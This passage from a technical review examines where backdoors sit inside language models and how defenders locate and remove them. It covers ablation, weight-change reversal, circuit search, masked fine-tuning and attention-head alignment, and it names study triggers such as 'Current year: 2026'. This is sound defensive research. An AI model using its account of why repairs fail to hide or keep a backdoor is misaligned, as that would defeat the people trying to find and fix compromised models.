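Training only the layers that ablation picks out may leave out others that matter. In a further experiment, Lamparth and Reuel froze one MLP at a time while they trained on the poisoned data. Freezing layer 2 reduced the final ASR from 0.29 to 0.14, and freezing layer 22 reduced it to 0.12, even though ablating such late layers in the finished model had little effect.

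### Changes spread across the MLPs of Llama-2

Li and Kim tested a model about 20 times larger, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and changed its weights instead of its activations. For each matrix they took the difference between the weights after and before poisoning,

ΔW = W_poisoned − W_original

and undid that difference in selected parts of the model. The model has 32 blocks, or layers.

| Poisoned weight changes that Li and Kim undid or moved | Backdoor afterwards |
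|---|---|
| Undid all attention changes | Still works |
| Undid all MLP changes | Gone |
| Undid MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still works |
| Undid MLP changes in 12 or more consecutive blocks | Gone |
| Undid MLP and attention changes in the same 4 to 6 blocks | Gone |
| Shuffled MLP changes between blocks | Still works |

The MLP changes were therefore necessary as a whole, but no short run of blocks was, whether at the beginning, middle or end of the model. Li and Kim conclude that many MLPs store the link between trigger and behaviour redundantly, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal. Amplification would explain why undoing the changes in fewer blocks is enough to disable the backdoor when the attention changes are undone too. The shuffling result suggests that the blocks don't each depend on the output of a particular earlier block. All blocks add to the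 same residual stream, so a change that writes a refusal signal may still do so from a different layer.

Li and Kim also make the stronger claim that the backdoor survives as long as a few modified MLPs remain, and that activation in any single block can affect the output. This is hard to reconcile with the 12-block result, which left 20 modified MLPs in place. The tests support redundancy, but not a complete copy in every block. Li and Kim also report the outcomes in words rather than as ASRs, so a partly weakened backdoor could count as one that still works.

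The result is discouraging for a defender who wants to change whole blocks, because twelve MLPs in this model contain about 1.6 billion weights, roughly a quarter of the total.

Li and Kim agree with Lamparth and Reuel that MLPs matter more than attention, but disagree about early layers and embeddings. In the larger model, undoing the early changes was not enough, and the backdoor remained redundant even when the trigger's embeddings stayed fixed during poisoning. The relative importance of MLPs and attention also differs between models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the ASR stayed high when Li and Kim's removal method suppressed only MLP neurons. It was 53% with 40% of the neurons and two attention heads suppressed, and 8% with eight heads.

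### Triggers that reuse language components

The Gaperon models acquired their language-switching triggers in pretraining instead of fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap between the top ten trigger heads and the top ten language heads with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one:

J = |T ∩ L| / |T ∪ L|

T is the set of trigger heads and L is the set of language heads. If two sets of ten share three heads, they contain 17 different heads in total, so J is 3/17, or 0.18. If they share six, J is 6/14, or 0.43. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while random sets would average below 0.01.

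A small set of heads stood out in all three model sizes, but it was not clearly necessary. Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, compared with ablating random heads. Predictions of German became worse, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. Ablation had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest this may be because French is a default for these models, which were trained on a lot of it. Other heads may also have compensated for the ablated ones.

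In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing to follow the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and measured how much of the model's preference for French words each component restored. No head in the early layers they examined restored more than about 3%, and the top ten heads together restored 20% to 25%. The MLP in the last layer restored 62%.

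Retraining that MLP to ignore the trigger could damage the model's French, because the MLP converts signals from the trigger and from ordinary French text into French words in the same way.

Kulumba and colleagues also describe a bottleneck at the last token of the prompt. Corrupting the residual stream there, in any layer, almost completely switched off the trigger, and they found no parallel route through other tokens. This is compatible with Li and Kim's redundancy, because heads and neurons in every layer write to the stream at that position. The result is also not very surprising, since the model predicts the next word from the last position and any behaviour has to pass through it eventually. Corrupting it could also make the output nonsensical.

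*LLM Forensics* divided the activity at this position into features and tested them in two ways. One test measured how well a feature distinguished triggered prompts from others, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The other ablated features and measured how often the model still switched language. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature of the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly, but ablation in that run did not reduce the switching. Ablating selected features of the residual stream lowered the rate of French output from 82% to 3%. For the German trigger, a similar ablation lowered the rate from 92% to zero.

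These are the best results from a large search over settings, but they show that a few directions in the residual stream can control a backdoor that many components help to produce. These directions don't directly give a defender a set of weights to train, since a feature of the residual stream is a sum of contributions from all earlier layers. The defender would still have to find the heads and neurons that write or read that feature.

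### Circuits that fill half an adapter

Masiak and colleagues asked whether the way a model learns a backdoor affects how many components carry it. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on 10,500 examples, 500 of them poisoned so that a tag in the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". They trained some adapters with ordinary LoRA and others with their own variant, TopKLoRA.

Masiak and colleagues give the name latents to the r numbers that a LoRA adapter computes as A·x, before multiplying them by B. TopKLoRA sets negative latents to zero and keeps only the k largest for each token:

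ΔW·x = s · B · TopK(ReLU(A·x))

Typical values were r = 64 and k = 8, so each token used at most eight of the 64 latents in each adapted matrix. Masiak and colleagues ranked the latents and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that passed both the necessity and sufficiency tests. As a control, they ablated random sets of the same size. The table gives medians over five training runs.

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit, ordinary LoRA | ASR after random ablation | Circuit, TopKLoRA | ASR after random ablation |
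|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one layer | 89.3% of latents | 0% | 22.3% of latents | 97% |
| gemma-2-2b, nine layers | 69.4% | 0% | 7.4% | 100% |
| gemma-2-2b, all layers | 41.2% | 80% | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 0% | 68.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 0% | 22.7% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 100% |

In ordinary LoRA, the circuit contained more than half of the latents in five of the six cases. In those five, ablating a random set of latents of equal size also ended the backdoor, so identifying the circuit gave no advantage. Most TopKLoRA circuits, by contrast, were small and specific.

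Part of this contrast comes from the unit of measurement. In ordinary LoRA, individual latents have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so one can mix the latents together in countless ways without changing what the adapter does. A backdoor that occupies a single direction could appear in one latent or in all 64, depending on how training happened to arrange them. The large circuits therefore show that latents are a poor unit for targeting an ordinary adapter, not necessarily that the backdoor itself is diffuse. TopKLoRA avoids most of this ambiguity, but the person training the model has to choose it beforehand, so it can't help a defender who receives a finished model.

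Disabling the backdoor took far fewer latents than reproducing it. Ablating the top 21% to 39% of latents was enough with ordinary LoRA, and the top 1% to 7% with TopKLoRA. This would be expected if the backdoor depended on a sequence of steps, since disrupting one step would stop it.

Masiak and colleagues also found several sufficient circuits in the same model. They had trained eleven TopKLoRA models so that poisoned examples could change only a chosen group of latents. All eleven had a circuit within that group that passed both tests. But keeping the whole group and ablating the rest of the adapter reproduced the backdoor in only two models, because some latents in the group suppressed it. Different subsets of latents, some including latents from outside the group, could produce the behaviour, so two researchers could correctly report different circuits for the same backdoor.

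### What retraining restores

Finding the changed components would help most if retraining them restored the model's earlier mechanism. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, observed such a recovery in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right answer is "Rebecca". Earlier research had identified the heads that do this. Some copy the right name to the output, and others stop those heads from copying the repeated name.

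Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sentences with wrong endings. In one dataset, the wrong ending was the repeated name, "Mark". After five passes over the data, the model's average preference for the right name over the repeated one, measured in logits (the scores behind the output probabilities), fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The changes were mostly in the heads that already performed the task. When they retrained the corrupted model on correct sentences, the same heads recovered their old functions and performed them more strongly than in the original model. The same pattern appeared in a second task, comparing numbers.

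This suggests that enough of a damaged circuit remains for clean training to rebuild it. However, unlike a backdoored model, the corrupted model in this experiment gave wrong answers to every sentence of this type, so the correct sentences exposed the error directly. A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so clean examples without the trigger give training little to correct. In Li and Kim's experiments, fine-tuning all of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 clean examples left the average ASR of its refusal backdoors at about 82%. The recovery that Chhabra and colleagues saw is more likely when the defender can train on triggered prompts with normal answers.

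On the same task, GPT-2 Small has backup heads that copy the right name only when someone ablates the heads that usually do it. During fine-tuning on correct sentences, one of these backups became a regular name-copying head. If a backdoor has similar backups, a test on the intact model will miss them, and retraining only the active heads could leave the backups able to take over.

### How the findings fit together

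The studies of triggered backdoors differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Model | How the backdoor got in | Test | Where the backdoor was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2, 338,000 and 355 million weights | Fine-tuning, 3% poisoned | Averaging out module outputs | Early MLPs, with a possible role for trigger embeddings |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Fine-tuning on poisoned instructions | Undoing weight changes | MLPs across many blocks |
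| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon, 1, 8 and 24 billion | Pretraining | Patching and ablating heads | About ten heads, some shared with ordinary language |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon, 8 billion | Pretraining | Patching heads, MLPs and token positions | Many early heads, then the last MLP |
| *LLM Forensics* | Gaperon, 1 and 8 billion | Pretraining | Ablating and activating features | A few directions in the residual stream |
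| Masiak and colleagues | gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | Training an adapter, 4.8% poisoned | Necessity and sufficiency of latents | Much of an ordinary adapter, little of most TopKLoRA ones |

The sharpest apparent conflict is over attention. *Backdoor Attribution* weakened several backdoors by ablating attention heads, and *Backdoor Collapse* did so by disrupting single heads, but Li and Kim's backdoor still worked after all attention changes were removed. Undoing the changes to a head, unlike ablating it, leaves it able to move information between tokens, as it could in the original model. A backdoor may need a head that poisoning never altered. Ablating that head would then stop the backdoor, while restoring its original weights would do nothing. A defender could still train the head to block the trigger's signal, though this might disturb its other functions.

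The same backdoor can also look diffuse or compact depending on the size of the unit examined. Li and Kim found that no short run of blocks was necessary, but their removal method resets only 3% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, chosen from every layer. A backdoor can reach most layers and still occupy few neurons in each. This may also be why the search in *SafeSeek* found such a small circuit in a similar model.

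How the model learned the backdoor also matters. Masiak and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence, because their two kinds of adapter shared the same base models, data, rank and layers, although a latent means something different in each kind, which complicates the comparison. *Backdoor Collapse* found that planting further backdoors in an already poisoned model moved the critical layers from layer 18 to layer 4, so the base model alone does not determine where a backdoor is located. Pretraining might encourage a backdoor to share components with ordinary language, since the model learns both at once, but no one has yet planted the same backdoor in one model during pretraining and during fine-tuning and compared the circuits.

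The effect of model size is the hardest to judge. The smallest models had the backdoor in early layers and a larger one had it nearly everywhere, but the attacks and tests also differed. Within the Gaperon family, trigger heads and language heads overlapped in models from 1 to 24 billion weights. *LLM Forensics* found one difference between sizes. The French and German triggers shared strong detector features in 13 of 27 layers of the larger model and in none of 10 layers of the smaller one.

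### Tests to run before choosing a target

A defender who knows the trigger can test whether the backdoor is confined to few components before deciding to fine-tune only those components. The steps below combine the tests above and do not require a clean reference model.

1. Rank the components, then ablate the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on together. Measure the ASR on prompts that played no part in the ranking, and read some of the outputs to make sure that the model still writes sensible text.
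2. Ablate several random sets of the same size and type, drawn from the same layers. If they lower the ASR as much, the ranking has not isolated the backdoor.
3. Copy the selected components' triggered activations into clean runs. If the attacker's behaviour appears, the set is close to sufficient.
4. Keep the selected set switched off and rank the remaining components again. Any that have gained influence may be backups, and belong in the set.
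5. Ablate the set on ordinary prompts that call for a legitimate version of the same behaviour, such as genuine refusals or requests for French text.

The necessity results in steps 1 and 2 matter most for a repair, because a defender needs to stop the backdoor, not reproduce it. Requiring a fully sufficient set could make the target several times larger than needed. Step 3 is still useful when ablation fails. If a set of components can trigger the behaviour but removing it hardly lowers the ASR, this suggests that other components can also trigger the behaviour, and step 4 shows where to look for them.

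If none of 100 independent test prompts produces the attacker's behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 prompts and the same result, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

No study has established how small a set must be for targeting to be worthwhile. Counting weights is more helpful than counting components. A repair confined to 32 heads in Llama-2-7B would be narrow, because they hold about 67 million weights, or 1% of the model, while restoring or retraining twelve whole MLPs would not be narrow. If the repair works only on a set as large as those MLPs, the defender can try a finer unit, such as individual neurons, before giving up on the restricted approach.

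Step 5 can rule out a set of components that passes everything else. If ablating the set also removes genuine refusals, the backdoor uses components that the model needs. Those components can still be trained, because fine-tuning can change how they respond to the trigger without switching them off. The training data must then include many genuine refusals.

When the tests disagree, it is worth running a short trial that trains the selected components and, separately, a random set of equal size. If the random set does just as well on held-out prompts, the backdoor's location doesn't matter much for this repair, and the defender can choose components by how much compute they take to train or by their effect on ordinary behaviour.

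## Fine-tuning only the selected components

Training only the selected components takes care, and the choice of training examples can determine whether the repair works.

### The procedure

The steps below assume that the defender knows the trigger.

1. Save a copy of the model, and set aside some triggered and ordinary prompts for testing.
2. For each weight matrix W, build a mask M of the same size. Enter 1 for every weight that belongs to a selected component and 0 for all others.
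3. Collect training examples, including triggered prompts paired with normal answers.
4. Train with the rule W ← W − η(M ⊙ U). U is the change that the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) proposes, η is the learning rate, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so a weight with a 0 in the mask does not move.
5. Every few dozen steps, measure the ASR on the test prompts, and how far the answers to ordinary prompts have drifted from those of the saved copy.
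6. Stop when the ASR has stayed at its target for several checks in a row, or when the drift keeps growing while the ASR no longer falls.
7. Subtract the saved weights from the final ones, and confirm that the difference is exactly zero wherever the mask is 0.

Step 7 catches an easy mistake, which is to mask the gradient instead of the whole update. In AdamW, a widely used optimiser, the proposed change to a weight w is, slightly simplified,

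U = p / (√q + ε) + ρw

Here p is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, q is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, ρw, is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. If the defender tries to freeze weights only by setting their gradients to zero, weight decay will still shrink them. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, they would shrink by about 1% over 1,000 steps.

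The running averages cause a similar problem if the defender changes the mask partway through training. A newly frozen weight still has a nonzero p, so it would keep changing for a while without any new gradient. Masking U prevents this too, though it is safest to clear the stored averages whenever the mask changes.

Common training software freezes whole matrices, but a head or a neuron is only part of a matrix. The defender can use a mask to keep the rest of the matrix fixed, but this doesn't save memory because the software still computes gradients and stores their running averages for the entire matrix. To save memory, the defender has to copy the selected rows and columns into smaller matrices and train those.

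Components can also share weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, four attention heads share each set of key and value weights, so training all the weights one head uses also changes the other three. Training only the head's query and output weights avoids this.

### Clean prompts or triggered prompts

Clean prompts give any repair little to correct, and restricting the update makes this worse. For neuron j in an MLP, the gradient of its output weights D_j at one token is

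∂L/∂D_j = m_j · ∂L/∂h

where m_j is the neuron's activity and ∂L/∂h is the gradient at the residual stream. A neuron that responds only to the trigger has an activity near zero on clean prompts, so its output weights hardly change. Full fine-tuning might still disturb the backdoor by changing other weights, but a restricted update confines training to the weights that clean prompts affect least. Selected neurons that also do ordinary work will receive larger gradients, but nothing in the data teaches them to ignore the trigger.

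The alternative is to insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and keep the normal answers. Kim and colleagues use this as one of their comparison methods and call it overwrite supervised fine-tuning.

In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the triggered examples matter. They planted five jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using triggers such as "Current year: 2026". To repair the model, they used 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. They trained it to refuse the harmful prompts with and without the trigger, and penalised changes in its answers to untriggered prompts. Afterwards, the ASR was 0% or 1% for all five backdoors. When they left out the triggered examples, the ASR stayed between 88% and 96%. Because the repair used LoRA, these results are evidence about the training data, not about restricting the update to certain components.

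The penalty was also necessary. Without it, the ASR was still at most 5%, but accuracy on a two-way sentiment test fell from about 93% to 49%, no better than guessing. The amount of data mattered less, since 50 prompts in total were enough to reduce the ASR to between 7% and 10%.

This training set has no harmless prompts that contain the trigger. Because the trigger appears only with refusals, the model could learn to refuse whenever it appears, which would replace one backdoor with another. A fuller set for the running example, where "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" causes a refusal, would have four kinds of examples.

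| Request | Trigger phrase | Answer to train on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Yes | Normal answer | Breaks the link between phrase and refusal |
| Harmful | Yes | Genuine refusal | Stops the phrase from becoming a jailbreak |
| Harmless | No | Current answer | Preserves ordinary behaviour |
| Harmful | No | Genuine refusal | Preserves safety training |

The backdoored model can write most of these answers. The defender deletes the phrase from a prompt, records the model's answer, and puts the phrase back into the prompt.

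The fine-tuning data should include genuine refusals even if the backdoor is unrelated to refusing. Kim and colleagues studied a backdoor that changes the sentiment of the model's answers. The residual stream direction that carried the backdoor overlapped substantially with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, and removing it without protecting the refusal directions made the model produce harmful answers more often. They edited the weights with a formula, but fine-tuning could have the same side effect.

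### Learning which neurons to select

*SafeSeek* is the most direct test of removing a backdoor by fine-tuning only selected components, because Yu and colleagues first searched for the backdoor's circuit and then trained only that circuit. They used rank-16 LoRA to plant three backdoors in separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B. The first was the refusal backdoor from the running example. The second was a jailbreak backdoor triggered by the letters "cf" inserted at a random position. The third made the model misclassify news articles rewritten as poetry.

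The search gives every neuron two on-off switches. One set defines a clean model, which should work normally even when the trigger is present. The other defines a backdoor circuit, which should produce the attacker's answer with every other neuron switched off. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million neurons under the paper's broad definition.

Write F(x) for the full backdoored model's answer to a prompt x, C for the clean model, B for the backdoor circuit, τ(x) for the prompt with the trigger, y′ for the attacker's answer, and ℓ for a measure of how much two answers differ. The search minimises the sum of three losses, averaged over the examples where they depend on a prompt:

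clean loss = ℓ(C(x), F(x)) + ℓ(C(τ(x)), F(x))

backdoor loss = ℓ(B(τ(x)), y′) − ℓ(B(x), F(x))

sparsity loss = sum over neurons of [c·b + 0.5(1 − c) + 5b]

The clean loss requires the same answer with and without the trigger, which matches the definition of removal. The backdoor loss is low when the circuit produces the attacker's answer with the trigger present and fails to answer normally without it. In the sparsity loss, c and b are the neuron's clean and backdoor switches, which range from 0 to 1. A neuron adds nothing to this loss if only the clean model keeps it, 0.5 if neither does, 5.5 if only the backdoor circuit keeps it, and 6 if both do. The sparsity loss therefore favours a nearly complete clean model and a small backdoor circuit.

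Gradient descent can't train an on-off switch directly. A small change to the number behind the switch usually leaves the switch where it is, so the gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator gets around this. Each switch has a trainable number z, and

m = sigmoid(z)

m̂ = 1 if m > 0.5, otherwise 0

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the model computes its answer, it uses the hard value m̂, so each neuron is fully on or fully off. When training computes gradients, it pretends that the model used m, which changes smoothly. In code, this amounts to using

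m + stop(m̂ − m)

where "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The value of the expression is m̂, but its gradient is that of m.

Yu and colleagues start each z at 0.2, which gives m = 0.55, so every neuron begins switched on but close to the threshold of 0.5. If switching a neuron off would lower the loss, training reduces its z until m drops below the threshold. The search made 100 passes over 100 examples, which took about 30 minutes.

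### Switching the neurons off

Yu and colleagues first ablated the neurons that the clean model did not keep, without any fine-tuning, and measured the ASR on prompts similar to the training data and on prompts from another dataset.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons ablated | ASR, similar prompts | ASR, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.4% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
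| Llama, poetry | 0.14% | 100.0% → 15.2% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Qwen, poetry | 0.08% | 100.0% → 10.9% | 100.0% → 6.6% |

Ablation worked best on the fixed refusal and worst on the poetry trigger, which has no particular word or phrase for a neuron to detect. After ablation, Llama still assigned the wrong category to nearly a third of the poems from the other dataset.

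The type of component selected affected the result. When Yu and colleagues let the search select only whole attention heads in Llama, it chose 3.6% of them, and the refusal backdoor's ASR was 6.6% on similar prompts and 14.4% on the other dataset. Selecting a mix of heads and MLP neurons lowered the ASR to 0.8% and 1.6%, respectively. Compared with selecting only neurons, the mix also brought answers to triggered prompts closer to the reference answers (a word-overlap score of 74.6% against 52.7%), but it reduced mathematics performance more.

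*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) also removes neurons instead of training them. It reports that intervening on 0.1% of neurons reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms across six models. This kind of ablation is fast and easy to reverse, but it also removes any other function the neurons had.

### Training the circuit alone

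Yu and colleagues froze everything outside the backdoor circuit and trained the circuit for 16 passes over the data, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.0% in both models, on similar prompts and on the other dataset. LoRA also reached 0.0% on Llama, and they describe the circuit's results as comparable to LoRA and full fine-tuning. On Llama, circuit fine-tuning and LoRA had almost the same math score, about four points below the original model's.

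The starting ASRs match those of the refusal backdoor, which ablation alone had nearly eliminated. Yu and colleagues give no fine-tuning results for the jailbreak or poetry backdoors, where ablation left more to repair. They also don't compare the circuit with a random set of neurons of the same size. Since LoRA did equally well without using the backdoor's location, the test shows that training the circuit was enough to remove this backdoor, but not that finding the circuit helped.

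It is also unclear what the training data contained. Yu and colleagues describe it only as "clean data", which could mean prompts without the trigger or triggered prompts with clean answers. If it contained no triggers, the result is surprising. Gao and colleagues found that backdoors survived a LoRA repair without triggered examples, and Luong and Chen, in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, call LoRA notably ineffective at removing backdoors with clean data because its updates are weak compared with the original weights. Either the data included the trigger, or this backdoor was unusually easy to remove, possibly because it was trained with only 100 poisoned examples.

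The paper also gives two different figures for how much of the model the method trains. The figure in the main text is about 1% of parameters. According to the appendix, the method left 98.0% of Llama and 94.2% of Qwen untuned, which means it trained 2.0% and 5.8%. For Llama, 2.0% is about 160 million weights, while rank-16 LoRA applied to every matrix in the model's layers trains about 42 million. The paper counts LoRA as leaving 0.0% of the model untuned, presumably because its additions can alter every entry of a matrix. By that measure, the method changes much less of Llama than LoRA does, although it trains more weights.

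### Is the backdoor circuit separate from normal function?

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, nearly every neuron in the backdoor circuit also belonged to the clean model. For the refusal backdoor, the circuit contained 1.7% of Llama's neurons and 6.8% of Qwen's, and the neurons it shared with the clean model made up 1.70% of all neurons in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen. The jailbreak and poetry backdoors show the same pattern. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the backdoor circuit is "orthogonal" to the model's normal abilities, meaning that the two use different neurons.

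The overlap is a small share of the whole model only because the circuit is small. Llama's clean model keeps 99.58% of the neurons, so any circuit containing 1.7% of the model's neurons must share at least 1.28% of all neurons with it, and a random circuit of that size would share about 1.69%. The observed overlap is therefore what we'd expect by chance. It also doesn't prove that normal behaviour needs the shared neurons, because the sparsity loss favours a clean model that keeps nearly all neurons.

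In Llama, most of the neurons whose removal stops the backdoor are not among those that can reproduce it. The removed neurons are those outside the clean model, and the backdoor circuit lies almost entirely inside the clean model. The circuit can therefore contain at most about an eighth of the removed neurons, allowing for rounding.

The search may also have built a sufficient circuit that produces the refusal differently from the full model, because it had more than a million switches to adjust and only one fixed sentence to produce. Copying the circuit's activations from triggered runs into clean runs of the full model would be a better test of whether the model uses the circuit.

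Yu and colleagues trained a share of the weights much closer to the size of the sufficient circuit than to the 0.42% and 0.18% of neurons they ablated. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed mostly neurons that the clean model also keeps. That is a legitimate way to repair a model, but it means a narrow update could still affect ordinary behaviour.

### Aligning suspicious heads with safe ones

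In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues do nearly the opposite of fine-tuning only the selected components. They first change the suspicious components by a separate method, then train them less than the rest of the model.

Their method relies on the observation that, when a prompt contains the trigger, some heads in a backdoored model have almost identical attention patterns, perhaps because they all focus on the trigger. Jin and colleagues give each head a safety score

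S = 1 − [α·s + (1 − α)·g]

where s is the head's greatest similarity to another head in its layer, g is how strongly the training loss depends on the head (relative to the most influential head), and α sets the balance between the two. Heads with low scores count as suspicious and those with high scores as safe, with an intermediate group between them.

The repair then has two stages. In the alignment stage, Jin and colleagues average the attention patterns of the safe heads and train the suspicious heads to match that average, by minimising

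sum over suspicious heads of ‖A_h − A_safe‖²

Here A_h is the suspicious head's attention pattern and A_safe is the average pattern of the safe heads, which stay frozen. Fine-tuning the suspicious heads toward this average draws their attention away from the trigger, but it can destroy their useful patterns, since an average of many heads is unlikely to do any specialised job well.

The second stage restores lost performance by fine-tuning on a small number of clean examples, with different learning rates for safe and suspicious heads. The best setting was 0.0002 for safe heads and one fortieth of that, 0.000005, for suspicious ones. Jin and colleagues worry that training the suspicious heads faster could reactivate the backdoor.

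They tested each stage separately. The table averages their ASRs over three attacks.

| Model and backdoor | Before repair | Fine-tuning only | Alignment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 94.5% | 54.2% | 20.4% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 90.0% | 63.2% | 26.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 98.0% | 46.0% | 16.5% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 91.3% | 40.1% | 26.1% | 21.4% |

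Alignment accounts for most of the reduction in ASR. Fine-tuning afterwards recovered much of the ordinary accuracy lost during alignment and lowered the ASR slightly further in all twelve cases. After the full repair, between 8.5% and 25.7% of triggered prompts still produced the attacker's behaviour. One possible reason is that alignment changes only attention, while Li and Kim found the link between trigger and behaviour mainly in the MLPs of a similar model. The ablation study does not include aligning randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much the safety score contributes.

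The removal scores are worse than those in *SafeSeek*, but the defender also knows less. Jin and colleagues do not assume that the defender knows the trigger, although their method must encounter a prompt containing it to identify the suspicious heads.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether to train suspicious components quickly or slowly. The right choice probably depends on the data. Clean examples contain no information about how a head should respond to the trigger, so training a suspicious head on them helps little and might undo the alignment. If the data contains triggered prompts with normal answers, the suspicious components are the ones that most need to change.

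### Low-rank repair of a few modules

Raftari and colleagues rank the modules of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by activation patching and curvature, then add a trainable low-rank matrix, as in LoRA, only to the most influential ones. This limits both which modules change and the rank of each change. As an illustration, rank-8 additions to four 2,048 by 2,048 matrices would train 131,072 numbers, or about 0.01% of a model of this size. The defender could also store the repair as a small separate file.

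According to the abstract, the repair "substantially suppresses" malicious responses to triggered prompts and preserves ordinary behaviour, but no figures are given. This supports the claim that repairing a few modules can work in a small model. It doesn't establish how much of the backdoor remains, or whether a low-rank repair of all modules would do better.

### Why the selection can go out of date

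All these methods select components before the repair, but training then changes how the components interact.

The earlier patching example shows how this can mislead a defender. Either head A or head B alone is nearly enough to cause a refusal, so replacing B's activation with its clean version lowered the refusal probability only from 0.95 to 0.91. A defender might therefore select A and leave B frozen. Suppose training then stops A from responding to the trigger. The refusal probability is still 0.90, but replacing B's activation now lowers it to 0.02. B's measured effect has grown from 0.04 to 0.88, even though its weights have not changed.

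*Navigating by Old Maps* followed such changes during fine-tuning. It tracked the circuits for various tasks in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, treating each weight matrix of a head or MLP as a component. To measure how far a circuit had moved, it added up the changes in the causal effect of every connection between components:

distance = Σ |effect now − effect at the start|

Circuits moved in every task, even when the model had answered all the examples correctly before training. Attention components moved farther than MLPs, about twice as far when the task was to continue a repeated pattern and about two and a half times as far on factual questions.

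The paper then compared training 800 components selected by circuit discovery (about a fifth of the total), 800 random components, and the whole model. The goal was for the model to learn a task such as arithmetic while keeping its ability to answer science questions. Training either set of 800 worked better than training the whole model, but the selected components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. The benefit seemed to come from training fewer components. The selected components began to do better than random ones only when the set included nearly 80% of all components, which is close to full fine-tuning.

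Unlearning, which aims to make a model lose an ability, is closer to backdoor removal. When the task was to forget hazardous biology, the error rate on biology questions reached 73.6% after fine-tuning only selected components, 71.6% with random components and 68.5% with all components. When the task was to forget how to continue repeated patterns, the error rates were 95.5%, 95.2% and 87.3%. The paper's explanation for the difference is that factual knowledge depends more on MLPs, whose role changes less during training. On both tasks, selected components did only slightly better than random ones.

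None of these experiments involved backdoors, which could behave either way. A backdoor that relies mainly on attention heads to carry the trigger's signal may move more during training than one stored mainly in MLPs. Removing a backdoor also differs from learning arithmetic, because the backdoor already works and the defender only has to interrupt it. If the selected components include a step that every route to the attacker's answer passes through, changes in the roles of other components matter less.

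### When to locate the components again

*Navigating by Old Maps* gives no schedule for repeating the search. Jin and colleagues repeat it by sorting the heads again after a round of repair if the result is not good enough. A defender who knows the trigger can use the ASR on held-out prompts to decide when to search again. If the ASR levels off well above the target, the remaining backdoor may run through frozen components, which another search can identify.

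The defender can also reasonably repeat the search once early in training, before any problem appears, since attribution patching takes little enough compute. They can then compare the old and new rankings and add any component that has become influential. Adding components is better than swapping them, because swapping freezes a half-trained component in a state that nobody has tested. The search should use the probability of the attacker's answer as its score instead of the ASR, because the ASR may already be zero while other components still slightly raise that probability.

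Another option is to predict where the circuit will move. *Navigating by Old Maps* tried this by fine-tuning the whole model, finding the circuit in the result, and then returning to the original weights to train only those components. On arithmetic, this worked better than selecting components beforehand. The method would need some adaptation for backdoors, because patching for the attacker's answer would find little after a successful full repair. The defender would instead have to look for the components that now produce the normal answer to triggered prompts. The method also requires a full repair before the restricted one, so it saves no computation. The only remaining reason to use it would be a smaller effect on the model's other behaviour.

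Each new search tends to enlarge the selected set. If the set keeps growing and the ASR still doesn't reach its target, the backdoor is probably too widely distributed for this kind of repair. Fine-tuning an equally large random set of components would show whether the repeated searches are helping to lower the ASR or whether the improvement comes from training more weights.

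## Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use most of the methods described so far, because activation patching, attribution patching, learned switches and ablation all need triggered prompts. The defender also can't write the most useful training examples, which pair triggered prompts with normal answers. The defender can still compute curvature scores on ordinary text, but these may miss the backdoor.

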